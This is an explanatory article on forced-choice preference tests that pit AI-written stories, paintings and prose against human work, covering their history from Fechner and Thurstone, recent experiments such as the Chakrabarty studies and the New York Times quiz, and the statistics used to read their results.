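# Testing AI Creative Work Against Human Work: Forced-Choice Preferences and Rating Scales

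## What is a forced-choice preference test?

In a forced-choice preference test, a person (the judge) compares two works and must pick the one they prefer. They cannot answer "equal" or "neither." Experimenters in psychology developed the method in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to measure how people respond to paintings, shapes and samples of handwriting. Researchers, AI companies and newspapers now use it to compare AI stories, pictures and music with human ones. They usually run it as a blind test, in which the judges do not know who or what made each work.

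### One trial, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model writes short stories as well as people do. The researcher asks a published short-story writer and the model to each write a 300-word story about two strangers waiting for a late ferry. A judge sees the two stories side by side on a web page, with no names attached. The question "Which story is better?" appears above them, and two buttons, "Left" and "Right", appear below. The judge reads both stories and presses "Right", and the page records one choice.

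The computer randomly assigns the two stories to sides of the screen, separately for each judge. Some people tend to prefer whichever story they read first, or the one on a particular side, and random placement spreads that bias evenly across the two stories.

Suppose a hundred judges do this and 58 of them choose the AI story. The win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which judges choose the AI work, is then 58 percent. A win rate of 50 percent is called parity, and people often read it as "AI matches humans". A win rate doesn't measure how good either work is or how strongly judges prefer one. The 58 judges may have thought the AI story was far better, or they may have barely been able to separate the two.

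Some preference tests offer more than two options. A tie option lets the judge call the two stories equal, and some tests split it into "both good" and "both bad". A test with a tie option is no longer a forced choice, and the researcher has to decide how to count ties in the win rate. In a graded comparison, the judge also says how much better the chosen story is, for example "slightly" or "much". With only two options, the test records the same result whether the judge slightly prefers the story on the right or finds the one on the left unreadable.

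### What the designer has already decided

Decisions made before the judging begins determine most of what the 58 percent can mean. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a real experiment that shows how many such decisions there are. It compared AI models with trained writers and collected 10,920 judgments.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had to choose the human reference, meaning the human works that judges compare with the AI work. The same model would have very different win rates against a prize-winning novelist with a month to spare and a student with twenty minutes. They recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA (Master of Fine Arts) programmes, paid them $75 for each excerpt and set no time limit. Each excerpt, of up to 450 words, had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman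 Rushdie. A model that wins has therefore beaten a skilled writer's imitation of Atwood, not Atwood's own work, and it might not beat what the MFA writer would have written unprompted.

The prompt also affects what the test compares. Writers and models received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. Because the content was set in advance, the passages could differ mainly in wording, voice and framing, and a writer who is good at inventing plots had little chance to show it.

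Researchers must also choose the AI model, its instructions, and whether the judges see its first attempt or the best of twenty. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. They first gave these models only the prompt. For each of 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on that author's complete works. The expert judges preferred the human excerpts to those from the prompted models but preferred the AI excerpts after fine-tuning, so the conclusion depended on which version of the AI they tested.

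The choice of judges can also reverse a result. Chakrabarty and colleagues used two groups of judges: the 28 writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a closely related experiment in which expert judges preferred the human writing to that of prompted models in 82.7 percent of cases, while lay judges preferred the AI writing.

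The wording of the question also matters. In one version of the task in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, judges chose the excerpt they thought was better written overall. In the other, they also saw a passage by the original author and chose the excerpt they thought better captured that author's style and voice. When the AI excerpts came from prompted models, general readers leaned towards the AI on the first question and showed no clear preference on the second.

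The judges had to choose between two options, with no ties allowed, and justify each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had an AI write their justifications. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the final percentage describes the preferences of careful readers, who may not read as most people do.

In the ferry example, a hundred judges compare one pair of stories. We can learn a lot about that pair from their choices, but very little about the next story from the same model. Chakrabarty and colleagues spread their judges over 240 pairs, with three experts and about twenty general readers judging each pair. This design is better for supporting claims about models and writers rather than about two texts.

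### Identification tests and ratings

A preference test asks judges which work they like more, while an identification test asks which work the AI made. The two are easy to confuse because the web page could look the same except for the question. But a judge can recognize the AI story and still like it more, or prefer the human story while believing a machine wrote it. A score of 50 percent on an identification test suggests that judges are guessing, but on a preference test it could also mean that every judge knew which story was which and half of them preferred the AI one.

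The other common alternative is a rating scale, an ordered set of answers such as 1 to 5, which judges apply to one work at a time. Someone rating the ferry story has no second story to compare it with and must rely on a private idea of what a 3 means. People can clearly prefer one work when made to choose, yet give lukewarm ratings. In *Original art paintings are chosen over their "color-rotated" versions*, novices choosing among a painting and three versions with shifted colours tended to pick the original. When they rated the pictures one at a time on a seven-step scale from strong liking to strong disliking, their average answer was neutral.

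### Fechner's visitors' book

People have confused preference with identification for as long as the method has existed. In 1871 an exhibition in Dresden hung two versions of the same painting, a Madonna with the family of the mayor Jakob Meyer. Scholars and artists were arguing over which was the original by Hans Holbein the Younger. Gustav Theodor Fechner, a German physicist who helped found experimental psychology, instead wanted to know which one people found more beautiful. He put out a book and a pen under a placard and invited visitors to write down their verdict.

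Fechner's preference test went badly. *Artists versus art historians?* (Bader, 2018) reports that 11,842 visitors left only 113 entries. Only a third of these were useful for the aesthetic question, because most people had written about which painting was genuine instead of which they preferred.

The test had other faults by modern standards. The Dresden version always hung on the left and the Darmstadt version on the right (Bader, 2018, *The Holbein exhibition of 1871*). The test also wasn't blind, because the Dresden picture was already one of the most celebrated paintings in Germany. Art historians now attribute the Dresden picture to Bartholomäus Sarburgh, who copied it from Holbein's Darmstadt original about a century later. A group of artists at the time had wrongly concluded that the Dresden picture was the original because they found it more beautiful and thought no copyist could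 have improved on Holbein. In *Gustav Theodor Fechner, the Holbein Controversy, and the Birth of Empirical Aesthetics*, the psychologist Ronald Hübner calls Fechner's results disappointing even from Fechner's own point of view. Hübner repeated the comparison with modern methods and got partly similar answers.

Fechner described a "method of choice" as one of the tools of a new experimental aesthetics. The experimenter presents several objects and counts which ones people prefer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics* traces the first thorough account of that field to his 1876 book *Vorschule der Aesthetik*. His best-known experiments concerned rectangles, and he concluded that people prefer the proportions of the "golden rectangle", whose long side is about 1.6 times the short one. According to *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited*, significant later evidence goes against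 that finding.

### Thurstone's idea

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis L. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a theory of what Fechner's counts of choices measure. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions does not always choose the same one. He concluded that a person's impression of a work's excellence "fluctuates" from one occasion to the next around a most common value. When someone compares two works, they choose the one that makes the better impression at that moment.

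If the typical impressions of two works are far apart, these fluctuations almost never reverse their order, and one work wins nearly every time. The closer the impressions are, the more often the order flips and the more evenly the choices split. We can therefore infer the distance between the works from the share of choices each one wins. In the simplest version of the law, both works fluctuate by the same amount and independently of each other. A work ahead by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) then wins about 76 percent of the time. The AI ferry story won 58 percent of the time, so it is ahead by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

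Thurstone acknowledged that this calculation rests on assumptions, one of which is that people's impressions vary equally for every specimen. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* he drew three specimens, A, B and C, each better than the one before but also more ambiguous, so that impressions of it vary more widely. Judges choose B over A and C over B equally often, 71 percent of the time, even though he made the gap between B and C 1.5 times as large as the gap between A and B. A story that people react to in very different ways must therefore be better by a wider margin to be chosen as often.

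Thurstone first stated the law for one observer who makes the same comparison many times, but in most tests of AI writing, many judges see each pair once. Applying the law to a group requires another assumption, which Thurstone thought safe enough: that the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of the work. AI prose could plausibly split judges this way. If half of them love ornate sentences and the other half can't stand them, an ornate story may win exactly 50 percent of the votes against a plain one, even though no judge finds the two close.

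A preference test also has no objectively correct answer. An experimenter who asks which of two weights is heavier can check the answer on a balance. Thurstone points out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the law of comparative judgment allows no such check, only proportions of judges who choose alike. He saw this as an advantage because it let him measure things that nobody can weigh. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs.

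### Why evaluators choose it

Judges do not need to share a numerical scale. A harsh reader who never gives more than 3 out of 5 and a generous one who never gives less can still agree on which of two stories is better, and their votes can be counted together without adjusting for how harshly each one scores. For the same reason, education researchers have developed a version of the method as an alternative to marking exam papers. Teachers compare pairs of students' work, and an algorithm turns their choices into a ranking.

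The task is also quick to explain and, for short texts, quick to do. More than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages in a blind quiz that The New York Times put online in 2026, according to a revised version of the paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues. That many people would probably not have worked through a scoring guide for literary prose.

A forced-choice test also doesn't require anyone to define "good". Critics disagree about what makes a story good, but a designer who asks "Which is better?" can let each judge decide privately. This is probably the method's greatest attraction for creative work, and it is also the source of most of the trouble in reading the results. Thurstone's first requirement was that the experimenter specify what the judges are comparing, and "better" hardly does that. One judge may choose a story for its plot, another for its clean sentences, and a third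 because the other story was sad, but the win rate combines their choices as if they had answered the same question. Thurstone's scale also has an arbitrary zero, so it places works relative to one another without marking where good begins. The ferry test could have come out at 58 percent whether both stories were publishable or neither was.

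## What have these tests found when AI work is set against human work?

In blind tests, general audiences have mostly preferred AI work, though often by only a few percentage points. Trained writers have been less favorable. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, they preferred human writing until the AI was fine-tuned, and even then they judged the AI prose better written by only a narrow margin.

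### Imitations of 50 authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran their experiment in two parts. In the first, they gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only a prompt. They matched three human imitations of each of the 50 authors one to one with three AI imitations, making 150 pairs. In the second part, they compared one excerpt from each of the 30 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o with all three human imitations of the same author, making another 90 pairs. Judges made 6,600 choices in the first part and 4,320 in the second, half about writing quality and half about style.

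The table shows the AI win rates. The figures for prompted models are averages over the three.

| Question and type of AI | Trained writers (28) | General readers (516) |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 80% |

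The prompted models differed widely, which their averages don't show. On quality, the trained writers chose GPT-4o and Gemini 19 percent of the time each, but Claude 43 percent. With its margin of error, Claude's figure ranges from 33 to 54 percent, so Claude may have matched the human writers even without fine-tuning. General readers ranked the models differently on quality, choosing GPT-4o 62 percent of the time, Claude 60 percent and Gemini 50 percent.

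All three models date from 2024, so the results can't tell us how a model from late 2026 would fare.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results mainly as odds ratios, which look larger than win rates. When trained writers judged the style of fine-tuned excerpts, they chose the AI excerpt 74 percent of the time, or a little under three AI choices for every human one, but the reported odds ratio is 8.16. The statistical model divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt (74 to 26, or about 2.86) by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74, or about 0.35). When judges must pick one of two works, the second number is always the inverse of the first, so dividing by it squares the odds, and 2.86 × 2.86 is about 8.2. The "six- to eight-fold" preference that trained writers showed for human prose over prompted models is calculated the same way, and means they chose the human excerpt a little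 over 70 percent of the time.

For the quality question, the web page also included instructions to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency explained as natural and smooth writing. The instructions didn't mention originality or surprise. Language models are good at smooth writing, so this wording may have helped them, but the experiment didn't test the question without the instructions.

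### The reversal after fine-tuning

GPT-4o was the only model the researchers fine-tuned, so its results alone give the fairest measure of fine-tuning's effect. Among trained writers, its win rate rose from 19 to 58 percent on quality and from 32 to 74 percent on style. Among general readers, who already liked its prose, it rose only from 62 to 70 percent on quality, but from 53 to 80 percent on style. The reversal therefore came mostly from a change in the trained writers' judgments.

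The two parts of the experiment didn't cover the same authors, since the first included dead ones such as Ernest Hemingway and Virginia Woolf. But the researchers also compared prompted and fine-tuned results for each author, combining both groups of readers. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of quality choices for 24 of the 30 authors, with a median gain of 13 percentage points, and its share of style choices for 29, with a median gain of 34 points.

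One of the clearest AI wins was an imitation of the novelist Marilynne Robinson. The brief was to write a narrator who reflects on longing while a woman called Sylvie is away in the woods. One human writer began, "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment," and continued in long, chatty sentences. The fine-tuned model's excerpt was closer to a sermon and began, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." Across its three pairings, the AI excerpt won 92 percent of the quality choices and 94 percent of the style choices.

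Results were closer for other authors. On quality, the AI's share ranged from 49 percent for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93 percent for Cheryl Strayed. The strangest case was Tony Tulathimutte, for whom the AI won 56 percent of the quality choices but only 18 percent of the style choices. The researchers suggest that some unusual voices are hard to imitate. That may be true, but each author's score depends on a single AI excerpt, so the model may have produced one poor imitation of him. He had also published only two books for the model to learn from, although the amount of training text made no detectable difference across the 30 authors.

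The researchers argue that the experts changed their minds because fine-tuning removes the habits that make AI prose recognizable. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. In the first part of the experiment, the more AI-like Pangram rated an excerpt, the less often trained writers chose it. Clichés explain only about 16 percent of this effect, and most of what put the writers off remains unidentified.

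The fine-tuned model beat the writers with help from GPT-4o, which the researchers used to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the model's excerpts. They also generated a new excerpt when one left out required content or repeated the original author's words.

### How much the judges agreed

The two groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

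| Question and type of AI | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Better written, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.26 |

These numbers mean that two trained writers judging the quality of the same fine-tuned pair chose the same excerpt about 84 percent of the time. Two general readers judging the quality of the same prompted pair did so about 55 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

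The trained writers' 58 percent win rate therefore combines pairs that the AI clearly won with pairs that it clearly lost, while the general readers' 57 percent reflects a slight preference for the AI on pairs that divided them almost evenly.

It also makes the experts' reversal on quality less certain than it looks. The main analysis puts the margin of error around their 58 percent at 52 to 64 percent, just above an even split. That calculation accounts for each reader judging many pairs, but not for three readers judging each pair and usually agreeing. When three readers nearly always agree, their votes provide little more information than one vote would. A rough correction for this widens the range to about 49 to 67 percent, which includes an even split. The 74 percent on style remains clearly above an even split after the same correction, so the evidence that the fine-tuned model was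 a better mimic is stronger than the evidence that it was a better writer.

### Why the companion paper gives different percentages

The companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon puts the experts' preference for human prose over that of prompted models at 82.7 percent, while the main paper's figures imply 73 percent. Both papers probably use the same expert judgments, since their agreement statistics match. The percentages differ because the main paper counts every judgment, whereas the companion paper takes the majority vote of the three experts on each pair and counts the pairs.

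A majority vote makes a lead look bigger. If three judges each independently choose the human excerpt 73 percent of the time, at least two of them will choose it in about 82 percent of pairs. The same happens after fine-tuning, where a majority vote raises the experts' preference for AI from 58 to 62.2 percent on quality and from 74 to 81.1 percent on style.

The two papers also used different numbers of general readers. The companion paper had 131, with five per pair, while the latest version of the main paper had 516, with 19 or 21 per pair. With 131 readers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and general readers after fine-tuning, but with 516, general readers favoured the fine-tuned AI by a clearly wider margin than the experts did.

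The smaller sample also supports a weaker claim than the one in the companion paper's abstract, that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing". When the AI text came from prompted models, it won the majority vote in 56 percent of pairs on quality and 47 percent on style. With 150 pairs, neither figure is distinguishable from an even split.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon went back to the writers some weeks later and told them which excerpts were AI. Of the 28 writers, 21 agreed to be interviewed. Several were shaken, and one felt "pretty horrified". Another admitted reading mainly for readability and wondered whether that had led them to choose the easier passage over the more unusual one. But to prepare for the interviews, the researchers had given each writer 15 pairs, all of which the AI had won. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the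 writer had chosen the AI excerpt over a colleague's. The writers would probably have been less shaken by a fair sample of their judgments, which would have included many human wins.

### Published authors against Claude

Neither paper compared AI writing with the famous authors' own work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that judges might have recognized the original passages or found them online. Despite that risk, on 9 March 2026 New York Times journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published the quiz "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?" It put short passages by well-known writers next to AI versions and asked readers which they preferred.

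The AI chose the human passages that its own writing was compared with. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, quotes the newspaper's explanation that it asked AI to choose "an existing piece of strong writing" and then produce its own version. The blogger thought some of the human samples weren't especially good. Another blog post, *I might not be human, after all* (2026), identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.5. A model asked to select a passage and then rewrite it may well favour one that suits its own strengths, so a human editor would have been a more neutral choice, though nothing suggests that Claude chose weak passages on purpose.

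*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, records how readers had voted on each pair:

| Genre | Human passage | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Fantasy | Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Science writing | Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Historical fiction | Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
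| Poetry | Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

The AI's average here is 51 percent, but it falls to 48 percent without the Sagan pair. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought that cutting Sagan's passage to a few sentences had weakened it by removing the argument for its claim. The other human passages have the same disadvantage to some degree, since an excerpt from a novel relies on the pages around it, while Claude could write a self-contained passage.

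People usually quote a higher figure for the quiz. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz to support their own findings, write that 54 percent preferred the AI text. This could mean that 54 percent of all choices went to the AI text, or that 54 percent of readers chose it in at least three of the five pairs. It isn't clear from the published accounts which is correct.

There is some evidence for each reading. The 54 percent could be a share of choices, since it falls between two recorded averages. The votes shifted as more people took the quiz, and the splits that *I might not be human, after all* recorded on 10 March average about 58 percent for the AI, against 51 percent in the LessWrong post. It could also be a share of readers, since the quiz ended by telling each reader whether they had preferred human or AI writing overall, and the newspaper could easily have counted those results.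 The two measures can differ. If every reader chose the AI in exactly three pairs out of five, the AI would have 60 percent of the choices, but 100 percent of readers would have preferred it overall.

The number of readers makes the result look more certain than it is. With 86,000 readers, the random error from sampling them is a fraction of a percentage point. But there were only five pairs of passages, and the AI's share ranged from 44 to 65 percent across them. If we treat the five as a sample of all the pairs Claude might have produced, the uncertainty around the average is about ten points in either direction, so another five could easily have put the human writers ahead.

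Many people also treated the quiz as an identification test. The Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* reported a score of "60 percent right", although a question about preference has no right answers. The quiz encouraged this confusion. According to a comment on the LessWrong post, it described people who mostly chose the human passages as either sharply attuned to great writing or "a lucky guesser". Some readers may have tried to spot the human passage and then chosen it, much as Fechner's visitors in Dresden wrote about which Madonna was genuine. Others may have recognized McCarthy or Bishop. Both would tend to raise the share of votes for human passages, so a strictly blind test of the same passages might have gone better for Claude.

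### Paintings

Viewers of paintings also leaned towards AI work in a study by van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). They paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with 50 images in the same styles, from Baroque to Post-Impressionism, made by DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI image generator. Students at Western Sydney University saw the pairs online. One group of 127 answered "Which artwork do you like the most?" and a separate group of 137 answered "Which artwork was generated by a computer?"

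Using separate groups avoids the problem with the Times quiz. People in the preference group didn't know that AI was involved. The researchers also mixed in 50 random pairings, including some of two human works or two AI works, to make the purpose harder to guess.

The first group preferred the AI images significantly more often than chance. The effect size was 0.48, which means that the average participant's score was about half a standard deviation above 50 percent. The researchers don't give the win rate in their text, but a rough minimum is 53 percent, which is about what an effect of that size would correspond to if participants' scores had differed only by chance. Real differences in taste between participants would make the win rate somewhat higher.

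The second group identified the AI images slightly more often than chance, with an effect size of 0.31. The AI images the first group liked best tended to be the ones the second group found easiest to spot (a correlation of 0.42). So whatever made these pictures look artificial did not put people off, and may have been part of the appeal. Differences in brightness, contrast and visual complexity did not explain the link. By contrast, trained writers in the prose experiment avoided the prompted excerpts that looked most like AI. The students' interest in art and knowledge of it made no difference to their preferences, but the researchers measured these with just three self-rating questions.

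Van Hees and colleagues found that students liked good DALL·E 2 images slightly more than small reproductions of minor paintings. They suggest that we may be seeing a shift in taste towards synthetic art, but their design can't support so broad a claim because several of their choices favoured the AI. They left out the painters' famous works, which may be famous partly because people like them. They picked the AI images by hand and removed the obvious failures. They also cropped every picture to a square and displayed it at 200 by 200 pixels, too small to show brushwork or texture. The researchers acknowledge all of this.

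### Medium, model and length

In both prose and painting, audiences without special training modestly preferred AI work. In his newsletter essay about the Times quiz, *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read calls it well established that people "consistently if modestly" prefer the AI output in blind comparisons. He also cites a 2024 image test by the blogger Scott Alexander that had similar results to the quiz. AI's large lead in these experiments, 70 to 80 percent among general readers, came only after researchers had trained a model on the author it was imitating.

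These tests can't show whether newer models win more often against human work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 60 percent of general readers' quality choices in 2025, while Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, won about 54 percent in the 2026 quiz. The lower figure doesn't mean that Claude became a worse writer, because the older model was compared with writing students who were imitating someone else, and the newer one with McCarthy, Mantel and Bishop. The judges, the question and the type of passage also changed. Measuring progress would require testing successive models against the same human works with the same kinds of judges.

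*Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes more recent research in which readers often rated AI stories higher than human ones, at least until they learned who had written them. This is consistent with the preference for AI work in blind choices, and it suggests that the preference may not last once AI work is labelled.

The largest gap in these tests is the lack of longer texts. The longest text in any of the comparisons was 450 words, and the Times passages were single short paragraphs. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend short excerpts, arguing that they isolate the voice and style a writer has to sustain through a whole book, and that novelists also write their books piece by piece. But FlowingData (2026), a website about data and design, argues that the quiz's isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably favour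 human writers for now.

A novel made of bad paragraphs will be a bad novel, so it matters that AI can write good ones, but good paragraphs aren't enough to make a good novel. Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that excerpts of this length may not reveal plot, character development or structure. Readers of a short excerpt also can't see repetition across chapters. An excerpt may win a comparison because it opens with a striking aphorism, but readers of the whole book may be tired of aphorisms by the fifth chapter that starts with one.

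Chakrabarty and colleagues use their results to argue that AI could take sales from novelists. They calculate that a fine-tuned model can produce a novel-length text of 100,000 words for a median cost of $81, compared with $25,000 for one of their writers. As they point out, the $81 covers only the raw text, not the human work of steering and editing it into a book. Their judges never read such a book, only passages that take about two minutes to read.

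## How are thousands of choices turned into one result?

The simplest summary of a set of choices is the win rate. Researchers first check whether judges with no preference could have produced it by chance. In the ferry-story test, 58 of 100 judges chose the AI story. If every judge had tossed a coin instead, the number choosing the AI story would vary around 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and a split at least as uneven as 58 to 42, in either direction, would occur about 13 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when that probability is below 5 percent, so the ferry-story result is not significant. If 580 of 1,000 judges had chosen the AI story, the win rate would be the same, but coin tosses would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million tries.

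For win rates near 50 percent, the margin of error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of choices. That is 10 percentage points for 100 choices, 3 for 1,000 and 0.3 for 86,000. If a much larger group of similar judges read the two ferry stories, the AI's share could plausibly be from 48 to 68 percent.

### How many choices are enough?

According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a test needs about 2.63/d² judgments to have a 90 percent chance of a significant result. Here d is the difference between the true win rate and 50 percent, written as a decimal.

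The 2.63 comes from two requirements. The observed win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50% to count as significant. The true win rate must be 1.28 standard errors further out, so that only one test in ten misses the difference by chance. The true win rate's distance from 50%, d, must therefore be 3.24 standard errors. With n judgments, the standard error is 0.5/√n, so d = 3.24 × 0.5/√n. Solving for n gives 2.63/d².

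| True win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 26,300 |
| 54% | 1,640 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 58% | 411 |
| 74% | 46 |

Detecting a win rate half as far from 50 percent takes four times as many judgments. The ferry test, with 100 judges, had only about one chance in three of detecting a true win rate of 58 percent. If it had found no difference, that would have been weak evidence that the stories were equally good.

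Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a website where users give a prompt to two unnamed AI models and pick the better response. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 clear choices each, 6 (17.6 percent) had a win rate within 10 points of parity. The median pair among those six would need about 500 judgments. The other contests were mostly lopsided, and the median across all 34 pairs would need only 26. Close results were about as common in a set of image comparisons (14 percent) and much more common in a set of code comparisons (41 percent). Many results for AI and human creative work are also close to parity, so small tests will often be inconclusive.

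An ordinary significance test becomes unreliable if a researcher checks it after every vote and stops once the result looks significant, because the running total gets many chances to cross the threshold by luck. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that allows constant checking, which can save money by ending a study early. It works like a series of bets on one side. A bettor who expects that side to win 60 percent of the time starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 after each win and by 0.8 after each loss. If judges do not favour that side, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, so the researcher can stop as soon as it does.

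They also choose the prompts that seem most likely to separate two models, then reweight the evidence so that it still applies to the full set of prompts. The weights matter because a win rate is an average. If a model wins 90 percent on one prompt and 60 percent on another, its win rate is 75 percent when the two count equally, and 82.5 percent when the first counts three times as much. Their full procedure ranked models with about 7 to 22 percent of the usual judgments, but it is designed to find the winner, not to measure the size of the win.

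### Scores for three or more works

A single win rate is enough when one AI work faces one human work. With more works, some may have met strong opponents and others weak ones, so their win rates aren't directly comparable. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each work a score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one work beats the other:

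P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

In this formula, a and b are the scores of works A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The formula is close to Thurstone's law but uses a slightly different curve to convert the gap between scores into a share of choices. Equal scores give each work 50 percent of the choices, a gap of 0.69 gives the higher-scoring work 67 percent, and a gap of 1.39 gives it 80 percent.

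The model is easier to follow in odds, which are the choices for a work divided by the choices against it. Suppose judges prefer story A to story B by 2 to 1, and story B to story C by 2 to 1. Each gap is 0.69, so the gap between A and C is 1.39. The model predicts that judges will prefer A to C by 4 to 1, even if nobody has compared them.

Real choices rarely fit so neatly. Suppose 100 judges compare each pair, and A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, but A beats C by only 70 to 30. A computer searches for the scores that make these choices most probable and finds about 0.53 for A, 0 for B and −0.53 for C. These scores correspond to win rates of 63 percent for A over B, 63 percent for B over C and 74 percent for A over C. None of these rates matches the actual votes, but together they give each story the same total number of wins as the votes did.

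Scores are a worse compromise when preferences run in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, the three stories get identical scores. Someone who saw only the scores would think judges couldn't choose between the stories, even though every comparison had a clear winner. This could easily happen with creative work, where judges may notice the plot in one pairing and the prose in another.

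Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, tested how well rankings preserve the order found in direct comparisons. In 244,978 comparisons of 57 models from Chatbot Arena, they looked for triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept 77 percent of these triples in order, while Elo, a rating system from chess, kept 68 percent. In a smaller dataset where every model had about the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry ranking was almost the same as a ranking by plain win rate, with a correlation of 0.98. Bradley-Terry is therefore most useful when some works have had many more comparisons or much harder opponents than others.

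Like Thurstone's scale, the Bradley-Terry model has no natural zero. Adding 5 to the scores of A, B and C doesn't change the gaps between them or the model's predictions. A score of 1.39 therefore can't mean "good" by itself. Elo ratings use a larger scale but also have no natural zero. A 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 64 percent whether the ratings are 1,400 and 1,300 or 400 and 300.

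Counting wins also hides how badly a work lost. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its comparisons, and then a fault turns every twentieth story into gibberish. Its win rate falls only to 57 percent, because a gibberish story counts as one loss, the same as a story that loses narrowly. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found a similar effect when they added long random strings to 5 percent of AI-generated texts. The models with damaged texts fell towards the bottom of rankings based on average distance from a reference text, but their Bradley-Terry rankings barely moved. Such failures might matter a great deal to a publisher who has to read every story before printing it.

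### Reading an odds ratio

Many papers report odds ratios, which are easy to misread, instead of win rates. The ratios Chakrabarty and colleagues report for fine-tuned AI are the square of the odds that judges choose the AI excerpt.

If p is the AI's win rate, then:

OR = (p/(1 − p))²

Taking the square root of both sides and solving for p gives:

p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

The formula reproduces all four win rates reported for fine-tuned AI. The "misreading" column shows the win rates a reader would get by treating each ratio as plain odds, such as 8.16 choices for the AI to every one for the human.

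| Judges and question | Odds ratio | Misreading, OR/(1 + OR) | √OR/(1 + √OR) | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 8.16 | 89% | 74% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 1.87 | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 16.65 | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 5.42 | 84% | 70% | 70% |

The formula also works for margins of error. The first odds ratio's range of 4.69 to 14.2 converts to win rates of 68 to 79 percent, so the result is less uncertain than the wide range of odds ratios makes it look.

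The squaring comes from how the researchers arranged their data. They entered each judgment as two rows, one for the excerpt the judge chose and one for the excerpt the judge rejected, then compared the AI rows with the human rows. If they had entered each judgment once, as a win or loss for the AI, the same votes would have given odds of 2.86 instead of an odds ratio of 8.16. Both numbers are correct, but a reader can't safely convert an odds ratio without knowing which arrangement produced it. When a paper also gives predicted probabilities, as this one does, those are better to quote.

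The formula is approximate for the prompted models, because the researchers averaged three models on the logarithmic scale before calculating the ratio, but it is accurate to within about a percentage point. For example, the trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 on quality converts to a win rate of about 27 percent.

### Many readers, few works

All the margins of error so far account only for chance in who happened to judge. The result also depends on which works they happened to judge, and adding judges doesn't reduce that source of error.

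The New York Times quiz had 86,000 readers but only five pairs of passages, so nearly all of the uncertainty about how Claude compares with good human authors comes from the small number of passages.

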